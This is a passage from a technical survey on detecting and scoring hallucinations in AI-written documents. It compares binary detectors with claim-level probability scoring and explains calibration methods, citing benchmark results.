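and the remainder is the probability that the document is inconclusive. If each of document A's claims has a 0.01 chance of contradiction and a 0.04 chance of having no evidence, the document is supported with probability 0.36, contradictory with probability 0.18 and inconclusive with probability 0.46. Most of A's any-error probability of 0.64 therefore comes from missing evidence, and another search might remove some of it.

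Published scores often merge the three verdicts into two, but in different ways. Huang and colleagues count both contradictory and inconclusive sentences as unsupported. Miyai and colleagues don't count a claim missing from the original paper as an error if it is a reasonable addition. In a report with 280 supported claims, 4 contradicted claims and 16 without evidence, the error rate is 6.7% if the last two groups both count as errors, and 1.3% if only contradicted claims do. It is therefore better to report all three counts.

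## Using binary detectors instead, and what they lose

The formulas for the expected number of errors and the probability of at least one error need a score for every claim, which a binary detector doesn't give. The detector may be a large model that reads everything at once, a smaller model that marks unsupported words, or a classifier that turns a risk score into a verdict by applying a cut-off.

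### One judge for the whole document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use nothing else. A large model is given the request, the document and the full response, and fails the response if the document leaves even one claim that needs support unsupported. Three models act as judges because a model tends to rate its own writing too highly, and the score is the average share of responses they pass. A separate check fails responses that avoid the question, since a vague answer contains little that could be wrong.

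The verdicts depend heavily on the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on about 400 human-labelled responses. GPT-4o missed 18% of the unsupported responses with one prompt and 98% with another. With the prompt that led it to miss the fewest, it also wrongly flagged 39% of the sound responses. With the prompts the researchers finally chose, the three judges missed between 32% and 56% of the unsupported responses.

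In December 2025, Google revised the benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). The revision kept the requests and the rule but changed the prompt and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The researchers tested both judges on 320 labelled responses. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Sound responses wrongly failed | Accuracy |
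|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |
| Passing everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 78.8% |

Passing every response would have been more accurate than using either judge, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when most documents are sound. The judges may still be useful for ranking models, because some of their mistakes cancel out in an average. Gemini misjudged 77 responses, but it passed 245 in total, close to the 252 that deserved to pass. This doesn't help someone deciding whether to release a single report. Both judges are more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

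### Marking the unsupported words

Detectors that mark individual words need training data in which the unsupported words are marked. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark every unsupported passage in 17,790 responses from six models. The models answered questions, summarised news or described businesses using supplied material. The annotators also recorded whether each passage conflicted with the source or added something to it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. Two annotators agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination for 91.8% of responses, but they agreed on only 78.8% of the passages. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public collection of this kind with human labels fine enough to test detectors token by token.

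Researchers usually count a whole response as a failure if any passage in it is marked. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this and acknowledges that this method ignores the severity and type of each hallucination. A response with one subtle addition gets the same label as one full of invented facts.

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained a 396-million-parameter model on RAGTruth. The model takes the source, the question and the answer together as input and gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a span, and one span is enough to flag the answer. If the source lists the 1903 physics laureates and the answer adds Ernest Rutherford, the tokens in his name might get 0.9 and the other tokens in the sentence 0.05.

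A detector's recall is the share of hallucinated answers it flags, its precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect had a precision of 80%, a recall of 78% and an F1 of 79.2%. Its F1 was much higher on business descriptions (88.5%) than on news summaries (59.7%), where it missed 44% of the hallucinated answers. When it had to identify the hallucinated words rather than flag whole answers, its F1 was 58.9%.

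Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, extended this method to code, the output of programming tools, and documents with headings and tables. They started with correct answers and had a language model change small parts of them, for example by replacing a function name with an invented one. This gave them the exact position of each error. They then trained a model with 2 billion parameters to find the errors:

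| Material | F1 for flagging answers | F1 for finding the words |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 83.5% | 60.2% |
| Tool output | 90.7% | 71.9% |
| Research papers | 94.2% | 74.9% |
| Wikipedia pages | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| RAGTruth | 81.8% | 57.4% |

RAGTruth has the lowest scores in the table and is the only collection whose errors occurred naturally, so the detector would probably do worse on real research reports than its 94.2% score on papers suggests. Progress on RAGTruth has been slow. The new model beats LettuceDetect by less than three points and is still behind RAG-HAT, a larger model from 2024 that scored 83.9%.

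F1 can also make a useless detector look reasonable. About half the answers in the code test contain an error, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 67%. Neither MiniCheck nor the original LettuceDetect had been trained to check code. MiniCheck scored the same 67%, with 100% recall and 50% precision, and LettuceDetect scored 68.4%.

### Putting a cut-off on a risk score

*HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to give each answer a risk score from 0 to 1. The score combines three measurements from the model that wrote the answer, which are the probability of each chosen token, how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives, and its internal state at each token. On 300 human-labelled answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.874. Of the fifth of answers scored as riskiest, 96.5% were wrong, about twice the overall rate.

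Choosing a cut-off turns HaluNet into a binary detector. Lowering the cut-off catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Keeping the original score as well takes no extra work and lets users rank documents that get the same verdict. However, Tong and colleagues warn that the score isn't a calibrated probability.

HaluNet also reads no more than 50 tokens of an answer, so it can't be applied directly to a report. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) argues that a single label is not enough for a long response, which can contain both correct and incorrect claims. Its classifier scores each name, date and citation from the model's internal state. With Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text.

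### What a single verdict leaves out

The three invented documents from the discussion of aggregation rules show the cost of reducing scores to a verdict. Suppose a detector flags every claim with a support probability below 0.5 and fails any document with a flag:

| | A: twenty claims at 0.95 | B: nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.19 | C: ten at 0.99, ten at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 0 | 1 | 10 |
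| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Any-error probability | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Expected number of errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 |

Document A passes because the detector rounds twenty small risks down to zero. B and C get the same result, although half of C needs rewriting.

A different detector might estimate the probability that a document contains any error and apply the 0.5 cut-off to that. It would flag all three documents, so it would catch A but no longer distinguish between them. The result depends on whether the detector applies the cut-off to each claim or to the whole document, and a label of "hallucinated" doesn't show which it used.

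### Why long documents set off more false alarms

If one flag is enough to fail a document, false alarms grow with length just as they do under the minimum rule. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the detector wrongly flags a supported claim. If its mistakes are independent, it leaves all $n$ claims of an error-free document unflagged with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, so it wrongly fails the document with probability

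$$P(\text{false alarm})=1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

The table uses $\alpha=2\%$. The last column is for a document with exactly one unsupported claim, which the detector has a 70% chance of catching.

| Claims | Error-free document flagged | Document with one error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 75% |
| 50 | 64% | 89% |
| 100 | 87% | 96% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

At 10 claims, the verdict is informative. At 300 claims, it is almost the same whether the document has an error or not. (How likely a flagged document is to contain an error also depends on how common errors are.)

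A stricter cut-off for each claim would help, but to fail only 5% of error-free documents with 300 claims, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one supported claim in 5,800. Few detectors achieve that rate, and doing so would mean missing many more real errors.

If the detector's false flags cluster in the same documents, fewer error-free documents get flagged than the formula predicts, but each flagged one gets more false flags. The formula also doesn't apply directly to a judge that gives a single verdict on the whole text. The judge's false-alarm rate may still rise with length, so it has to be measured on documents as long as the ones the judge will check.

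### What counting the flags recovers

The simplest improvement is to report how many claims the detector flagged. This separates B, with one flag, from C, with ten, but it doesn't help with A, which has none. A document with twenty claims at 0.55 is a worse case, because it also has no flags but its expected number of errors is nine, almost the same as C's.

A raw count includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors, but it is possible to correct for both on average. Let $F$ be the number of flagged claims, $K$ the number of unsupported claims and $d$ the probability that the detector catches an unsupported claim. The expected number of flags is $dK+\alpha(n-K)$, so a reasonable estimate of $K$ is

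$$\hat{K}=\frac{F-\alpha n}{d-\alpha}.$$

In an earlier example, a judge flagged about 41 claims in a 300-claim report with 15 unsupported claims. With that judge's rates, $d=0.67$ and $\alpha=0.11$, the correction gives $(41-33)/0.56\approx 14$, close to the true 15.

For a single report, though, the estimate is very uncertain. Even if the judge's mistakes are independent, the number of flags typically varies by about 6 between such reports, which changes the estimate by about 10. An estimate of 14 could easily come from a report with 5 errors or one with 25. Averaging over a hundred similar reports reduces the estimate's typical error to about 1, provided the two rates are right for that kind of text. Counting flags is therefore much better for monitoring a model than for judging one document.

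Niu and colleagues tested whether counting the passages a detector marks as hallucinated helps to choose between two answers. For each of 450 requests, they had answers from two models with similar hallucination rates. With Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, choosing at random gave a hallucinated answer 52.4% of the time. Choosing the answer with fewer marked passages lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no marked passages lowered it to 19.3% but left 122 requests without an answer.

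The two rules differ only when both answers have marks, so these figures imply that nearly all the answers chosen for those 122 requests contained a hallucination. Picking the answer with fewer marks may have produced texts with fewer errors, but the experiment measured only whether an answer had any.

The number of passages a detector marks can differ from the number of false claims, because one long passage can contain three false claims and a detector can mark one false claim in two places. Dividing the number of marked passages by the total number of claims therefore doesn't give the fraction of claims that are unsupported. The count also ignores how serious each error is.

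### When a binary detector is the better choice

The clearest advantage of binary detectors is their low cost. LettuceDetect checks 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor, so a million answers would take about five to nine hours. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid about one cent per answer to check claims against supplied documents with GPT-4o mini. At that rate, a million answers would cost roughly $10,000. Checking against the web costs more. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues spent about a cent per response on searches, before paying for the judge model.

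A yes-or-no verdict also suits a system that must either show an answer or withhold it. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) describes a detector for long source documents that lets a system highlight unsupported words for the reader or withhold any answer that contains them. A claim-based system would also have to reduce its scores to a yes or no to make that decision, although it could choose the cut-off with more information.

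Reading the whole document can also reveal errors that disappear when a detector splits the text into claims. Suppose one source describes a trial in which a drug lowered blood pressure, and another describes a trial of a different drug in which two patients died. A summary puts these facts side by side: "The drug lowered blood pressure. Two patients died." A claim extractor might turn the second sentence into "Two patients died in a trial", which the evidence supports. A judge that reads both sentences together might notice that they seem to describe the same trial.

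A model may miss an error even when it has the chance to notice it. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted spelling mistakes, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 planted errors when it received one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in batches of three and seven papers, and only 4 of 144 in batches of eight. In those batches of eight, it also reported errors that didn't exist, including a "telepathic squirrel".

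Parekh and colleagues advise keeping batches small, but they acknowledge that the model received the papers as links and may have failed to open them. That explanation seems more likely, since a batch of eight papers is hardly bigger than a batch of seven. In smaller batches, which are more relevant here, the model still missed about 40% of the planted errors, though the study is too small to give a precise rate.

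### Both routes on the same documents

Few experiments have run both binary detectors and claim scoring on the same documents. Most of them used answers or summaries of no more than a few hundred words. They also compared only the final verdicts, so they don't show how much better claim scores are at estimating the number of errors.

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) tested seven checkers on the same 2,100 responses, presented whole, as sentences, as shorter phrases, and as claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as ("Curie", "was born in", "Warsaw"). As in DeepFact, each response received the worst verdict given to any of its parts. Compared with checking whole responses, checking sentences raised the average F1 by 5 points and checking claims raised it by 10. Shorter phrases did worse than sentences, partly because they overlapped. The result probably favours the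 claim format somewhat, because the human annotators had labelled claims in that format.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) used one entailment model in two ways. When the model compared whole news summaries with whole articles, it caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries with 83% precision. When it compared individual claims with parts of the article, it caught 96–100%, but precision fell to 58–64%. F1 rose from 63.8% to 73.4–77.1%, depending on which model extracted the claims.

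The claim version fails a summary as soon as the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. This explains both the high recall and the many false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from splitting the summary, which separated pronouns from the names they referred to. On summaries of dialogue, nearly four out of five of the claim version's flags were wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues point out that the claim version also divided the article into parts of several sizes, while the whole-summary version didn't, so the gain may not come entirely from splitting the summary.

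When Jacovi and colleagues tested prompts for FACTS Grounding, each judge saw the same responses with a "response-level" prompt and a "span-level" one. With the span-level prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 21% of unsupported responses instead of 73%, GPT-4o missed 65% instead of 94%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 79% instead of 95%. False alarms rose by 6 to 16 percentage points. This suggests that a single judge looking for specific unsupported passages may provide some of the benefit of checking claims with less computation.

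The closest comparison comes from Yu and colleagues. Their system, RT4CHART, splits an answer into claims, checks each one against parts of the source and then against all of it, and fails the answer if any claim lacks support. They compared it with a single prompt in which the same model, GPT-4o mini, looked for unsupported passages in the whole answer. They also tested LettuceDetect and a commercial detector from the company Vectara. These are the results on 408 answers from RAGTruth with corrected labels:

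| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART, claim by claim | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 86.1% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 37.1% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that RT4CHART's F1 is 83% higher than Vectara's, a lead of 35 points. A single prompt that doesn't split the answer into claims already beats Vectara by 30 points, so most of the lead doesn't come from splitting. The remaining 5 points are probably a real gain, since repeated runs of RT4CHART varied by only about 1.4 points. Splitting helped much more with finding the unsupported words, where F1 was 40.4% for RT4CHART and 8.1% for the single prompt.

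The model mattered at least as much as the route. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 in RT4CHART raised F1 by 11 points on these answers and lowered it by 5 points on a larger set.

The labels probably also explain much of LettuceDetect's low recall. The original annotators marked 86 unsupported passages in the 408 answers, while the corrected labels mark 865. The original labels missed many small errors elsewhere in RAGTruth too. For example, one source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe" and the model wrote "John Doe". LettuceDetect was trained on the original labels, so it learned to accept many details that the new labels count as hallucinations.

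On the original labels, Kovács and Recski report an F1 of 79.2% for LettuceDetect, the binary detector, and 52.0% for RAGAS Faithfulness, which splits answers into claims. But LettuceDetect was trained on other answers from the same collection, labeled by the same annotators, and RAGAS was not.

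## Making the numbers mean what they say

Several of the formulas above treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the evidence supports the claim, but raw scores are rarely that reliable. The evidence may support 97% of the claims that one judge scores at 0.9, but only 70% of those that another judge does. The only way to find out a judge's actual rate is to have it score claims that people have already checked, then compare its scores with their verdicts.

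Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Let $p$ be the stated probability and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Claim scores are calibrated if

$$P(y=1\mid p=q)=q\quad\text{for every value } q.$$

For a document, the definition of calibration depends on which quantity the score estimates. If the score estimates the probability of any error, it is calibrated when about 30% of the documents that get 0.3 contain an unsupported claim. If it estimates the mean probability that a claim is supported, it is calibrated when the evidence supports on average 90% of the claims in documents that get 0.9. A system can be calibrated for only one of these quantities.

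### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a judge scores 100 claims, using only three different scores, and people then check all of them:

| Stated probability | Claims | Supported | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 too high |
| 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.15 too high |
| 0.35 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 too low |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims:

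$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b\right|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of claims, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the group's claims that the evidence supports, and $\bar{p}_b$ is the group's average score. The example gives $0.6\times0.05+0.2\times0.15+0.2\times0.10=0.08$. Real scores take many values, so researchers usually sort them into ten bins of equal width.

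The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

It is 0.160 in the example. Replacing each score with its observed frequency would lower the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.152. Giving every claim 0.75, the overall share of supported claims, would also lower the ECE to 0, but the Brier score would rise to 0.188 and the scores would no longer help find errors. Judging a method by its ECE alone is therefore risky. The Brier score also depends on the share of claims that are supported, so values from different collections aren't comparable.

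ECE also counts chance gaps between scores and accuracy as errors, so small samples make calibration look worse. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an average gap of 0.07 in a bin of ten claims scored 0.9. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error either. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a score that counted exact matches between replies to repeated questions had an ECE of 0.32 to 0.44 on biographies, which could mean the scores were too high or too low.

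### Documents that are partly right

A document score of 0.8 could mean an 80% chance that everything in the document is correct, or certainty that 80% of it is. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu et al., 2024) was early to point out this ambiguity, and replaced the single number with a probability for each level of correctness. For a report, this might be a 30% chance that the evidence supports every claim, a 50% chance that it supports between 90% and 99% of them, and a 20% chance that it supports fewer. The any-error probability is then 0.7, and the forecast also gives a rough estimate of the unsupported fraction.

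To test such forecasts, they calculated a separate ECE for each level $s$ and weighted it by how often answers reached that level:

$$\text{ECE-M}=\sum_s P(Y=s)\,\text{ECE}(s).$$

The tests used five models, three sets of questions and one set of news summaries. One method estimated the probabilities by comparing an answer with several new answers to the same question and treating each similarity as a vote for a level. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, averaging the similarities gave an ECE-M of 0.36. Keeping the similarities separate lowered the ECE-M to 0.29, and a better measure of similarity lowered it to 0.18.

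Their results also show that ECE-M can be misleading. A baseline that put nearly all its probability on the lowest level had an ECE-M of 0.28 on ASQA, although its forecasts had almost no correlation with the quality of the answers. Better models weren't always better calibrated. GPT-3.5's answers scored 73% for correctness and Llama 3 8B's only 55%, but GPT-3.5 had the worse ECE-M, at 0.27 compared with 0.14. The distinction between the two meanings of 0.8 is now more useful than these numbers, because all five models are obsolete and GPT-4 did most of the grading.

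### How far off raw claim scores are

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration claim by claim. Seven open models wrote long answers to three sets of requests, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The most dependable confidence score was a claim's agreement with 20 new answers to the same request. For the three smallest models, that score's expected calibration error was 0.10 to 0.14 on biographies and 0.06 to 0.09 on LongFact.

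Another score left out the new answers that didn't mention the claim. Its ECE on Llama 3 8B's biographies was 0.37, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary agreement score. Its ECE was higher because an invented detail gets a perfect score if it appears in one new answer and conflicts with none of the others.

When the same small models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, their ECE was 0.27 to 0.45 on biographies but only 0.04 to 0.10 on LongFact. The difference probably has a lot to do with how many claims were true, because a model that gives similar ratings everywhere will look calibrated on any dataset where the share of true claims happens to match those ratings. In Llama's biographies, 48% of the claims were correct and the ECE was 0.27. In WildHallu, a collection of entities from real chatbot conversations, 66% were correct and the ECE was 0.05.

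Zhang, Yang and colleagues also averaged the claim scores in each answer, and the averages looked better calibrated than the individual scores. For the agreement score on Llama's biographies, the ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.06 and the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.03. Some of the improvement in ECE occurs because scores that are too low cancel scores that are too high. In the 100-claim example above, the average score is 0.79 and the evidence supports 75% of the claims. If every document had that mix, the ECE of the document mean would be 0.04, half the claim-level value. The Brier score fell mainly because the share of correct claims in an answer varies much less than a yes-or-no outcome. A good result for the average is therefore no reason to trust the individual scores, or an any-error probability calculated from them.

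Judges that see the evidence can also be badly calibrated. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision model Jev on 19,513 sentences, 45% of which contained a deliberately inserted error. Jev compared each sentence with the original X-ray report. It put 12,377 sentences in its safest group, with an average error probability of 0.4%, but 16.7% of them contained an error. Many of these errors were typos or repetitions, which a fact checker can reasonably ignore. Even if all 1,638 typos and repetitions in the test were in that group, about 4% of the group's other sentences would still contain a factual error, ten times the stated rate.

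### Repairing the scores

The usual remedy is to fit a curve that converts the judge's raw scores into probabilities, without changing the judge. This requires a calibration set of claims labelled by people. The simplest curves use log-odds, $\ell(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number:

$$\ell(p')=\frac{\ell(p)}{T}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. If the evidence supports 97% of the claims scored 0.99, the right $T$ is about 1.32, which also turns 0.90 into 0.84. (The temperature setting that makes a model's answers more varied is different, because it changes the answers themselves.) A score of 0.5 doesn't change, so temperature scaling can't correct a judge's scores if it gives 0.5 to claims that are nearly all supported.

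Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down:

$$\ell(p')=a\,\ell(p)+b.$$

This corrects a judge that is generally too strict or too lenient. It assumes a smooth curve of one particular shape, so it can't correct scores that are accurate up to 0.8 and far too high above that. With either method, scores of exactly 0 or 1, which are common among agreement scores, must first be moved slightly inwards because their log-odds are infinite.

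Isotonic fitting assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled claims. In the 100-claim example, it would turn 0.35, 0.75 and 0.95 into 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. It would merge two neighbouring groups if they were in the wrong order. In the radiology study, isotonic fitting on half of the examinations, or nearly 10,000 sentences, cut Jev's ECE on the other half from 0.124 to 0.008.

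Isotonic fitting is flexible enough to produce overconfident probabilities when there is little calibration data. Suppose the 30 highest-scoring claims in a calibration set are all supported. Isotonic fitting will give every claim that scores as high a probability of 1, although a true rate of 95% would produce 30 out of 30 about a fifth of the time. A document with 50 such claims would then get an estimated probability of 0 of containing any error, when the true probability could be 0.92, assuming independence. Capping the fitted probabilities below 1 prevents an estimate of exactly 0, though the estimate may still be too low.

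| Method | Numbers to fit | Labelled claims needed (rough guide) | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | A few hundred | The judge is too strict or too lenient overall |
| Logistic fitting | 2 | A few hundred | The true curve has a different shape |
| Isotonic fitting | Many steps | Thousands | Extreme probabilities based on a few claims |
| Calibration by subgroup | At least 1 more per group | Enough in every group | Errors in groups nobody listed |

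None of these methods makes the scores better at separating correct claims from incorrect ones. Temperature scaling and logistic fitting with a positive $a$ keep the claims in the same order, and isotonic fitting can only add ties. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one right answer, such as multiplying matrices, so that grading mistakes couldn't affect the results. The models' raw confidence often failed to separate correct items from incorrect ones within the output. Calibrating such scores can at best give nearly every item the same probability.

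The curve also depends on what is labeled an error. In the radiology study, typos were labeled as errors, and 45% of sentences had an error. The resulting curve would probably greatly overstate the risk of error in real reports with fewer errors.

### Calibration by subgroup

Scores can be right on average but wrong for every kind of claim an editor cares about. For example, a judge might be as overconfident about numbers as it is underconfident about quotations. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, looked for this problem in biographies of 8,541 people, which they sorted into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex.

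Liu and Wu measured the squared gap between stated and observed frequencies. After logistic fitting, the average squared gap for Llama 2's agreement scores was 0.00022 over all biographies but 0.058 in the worst group, which they describe as about 263 times worse. The square roots of these averages give a typical gap of about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst group.

Their main remedy adds a term for each group to the logistic formula:

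$$\ell(p')=a\,\ell(p)+b+\sum_g\lambda_g\,m_g,$$

where $m_g$ is 1 if the claim belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise. This reduced the typical gap in the worst group from 24 points to 8 and slightly improved calibration overall. They also tried a method that repeatedly finds the combination of group and score range with the largest error, weighted by its size, and shifts the scores there. That reduced the worst gap to about 12 points.

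For a research report, it would make more sense to group claims by type, such as figures, quotations and statements about causes, or by the source of the evidence. Each group needs enough labelled claims of its own. Liu and Wu had about 6,800 biographies for fitting and used a language model to label the claims. A team with 500 hand-labelled claims could probably use only a few groups.

### Small claim errors become large document errors

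Suppose a judge gives every claim 0.99 and the evidence supports 97% of them. The ECE is 0.02, about as low as the best claim-level results in the atomic calibration study. For a document with $n$ such claims, assuming independence, the consequences are:

| Claims | Expected errors, stated | Expected errors, actual | Any-error probability, stated | Any-error probability, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
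| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 3 | 9 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

At 50 claims, the document seems more likely than not to be free of errors, but the actual chance is only 22%. At 300 claims, the estimated and actual probabilities of at least one error are both close to 1, but an editor would plan for three corrections and need nine.

The direction of the scores' errors matters more here than their size. If half the scores were 0.02 too high and the other half 0.02 too low, the ECE would still be 0.02, but the expected number of unsupported claims would be right. Anyone who plans to add up claim scores should therefore report, alongside the ECE, the average score minus the share of supported claims.

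It takes a lot of labels to rule out an error this small. If the true rate is 97%, a calibration set with 100 claims scored 0.99 will contain at most one unsupported claim about a fifth of the time, so the scores will look fine. To get the any-error probability of a 50-claim document right to within about five points, the claim probability has to be right to within about 0.16 points. Reaching a standard error that small takes about 3,700 labelled claims with scores near 0.99. At the pace of HalluHard's annotators, that is about 300 hours of work. (Conformal methods, covered in the next section, can control some error rates without calibrated probabilities.)

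### Calibrated claims in a miscalibrated document

Even perfect claim probabilities don't guarantee a correct document score. The clustering of errors discussed earlier is one reason, but there are others.

Calibration sets usually pool the claims from all documents, which gives long documents more weight. For example, a set might contain 100 memos with 10 claims each and 100 reports with 100 claims each, with every claim scored 0.97. If the evidence supports 99% of the claims in the memos and 96.8% of those in the reports, the scores are perfectly calibrated over all 11,000 claims. But the formula gives each memo a 0.26 probability of containing at least one error, when the true figure is about 0.10. Calibrating short and long documents as separate subgroups would fix this.

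The calculation excludes claims that the extractor misses, such as the causal links that SAFE left out, and these may well be wrong more often than claims about names and dates.

The claims may also not match the errors that people count. In the radiology study, Huang, Yang and colleagues added up Jev's probabilities that findings in a generated report were wrong or that it had left something out. In the tenth of reports with the highest totals, those totals averaged 8.5 errors, but two radiologists had counted an average of 5.3. One mistake in a report can affect several extracted findings, and a finding that one report doesn't mention isn't always a mistake. The researchers hadn't calibrated the scores, which may also explain some of the excess. However, Jev had understated errors in the sentence test, so a correction based on that test would have raised the totals further.

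### Fitting the document score directly

The alternative is to label whole documents and fit a curve that maps the document score to the observed error rate. If 60% of documents with a calculated probability of about 0.78 of containing an error actually contain one, the curve replaces 0.78 with 0.60. This corrects for clustering, missed claims and mismatched units without the need to measure each separately.

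A document-level fit has less data because each document provides only one label. Thirty documents with 50 claims each give only 30 labels. A claim-level fit would have 1,500, although claims from the same document partly repeat one another. If the documents are very long, practically all of those in the calibration set may contain an error, which leaves almost no variation to fit. It then makes more sense to fit the fraction of claims that are unsupported or the probability of a serious error.

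*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) fits the probability for the whole output directly. Its detector splits the source and the generated text into 320-token sections and uses two entailment models to compare them. A small classifier combines the highest and average entailment scores with simple features, such as length and shared words, into one score, which isotonic or logistic fitting converts to a probability. On HaluEval, a benchmark of sound and hallucinated outputs, the ECE was 0.011 for summaries, 0.005 for answers to questions and 0.013 for dialogue.

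These values are very low, but they may somewhat understate the calibration error. Goswami and Kurra trained the classifier in five rounds, so that it always scored examples it hadn't seen. They then fitted the final curve to those scores and seem to have measured the ECE on the same scores. An isotonic curve always has a low ECE on the data used to fit it. They also tested only on HaluEval, and they warn that noisy search results could make the detector less reliable.

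Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, offer a rough comparison of the two levels. They split answers into claims and scored each one by the model's confidence, by how often it recurred in new answers, or by a mixture of the two. They then applied temperature scaling or logistic fitting to the claims. They also applied both methods to the probability the model gave its whole answer. These are the ECEs on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the better of the two methods for whole answers:

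| Model | Whole answer, raw | Whole answer, fitted | Claims, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 |

Fitting whole answers worked better for three of the four models, although Abbasli and colleagues emphasise the exception, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's claim scores were well calibrated but less informative than its whole-answer scores, with a lower AUROC (0.62 against 0.77) and a worse Brier score (0.21 against 0.17). The answers averaged only three to five claims, so the experiment can't show which level is better for a long report.

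On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the ECE of GPT-4o's claim scores was 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o confidently repeating misconceptions, but their other figures imply that the scores were too low. The scores ranked answers worse than chance, yet if a user accepted the answers one by one, starting with the most confident, the running error rate would average only 0.2%. That is possible only if the test counted almost every answer as correct. Whatever the cause, the method was badly calibrated on these questions after being almost perfectly calibrated on trivia.

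With enough labelled documents, an evaluator can correct the probabilities for both individual claims and whole documents. The claim-level correction comes first, because an editor needs to know which claims to check. The evaluator then uses the corrected claim probabilities to calculate the probability that the document contains any error, and adjusts that result with a logistic correction that has only two parameters. All the claims from one document must be used for either fitting or testing, not both, or the test results will look better than they should.

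### A flag is a forecast with two values

A binary detector also makes a forecast, with two possible values that depend on how common hallucinated documents are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated documents (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of sound ones (its specificity). If 40% of documents contain hallucinations, then out of 1,000 it correctly flags 320 and wrongly flags 60, so a flagged document has an 84% chance of being hallucinated. If only 5% do, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so the chance is 30%.

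| Share of bad documents | Chance of hallucination if flagged | Chance of hallucination if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84% | 13% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |

With odds, the calculation takes one step:

$$\text{odds after a flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}.$$

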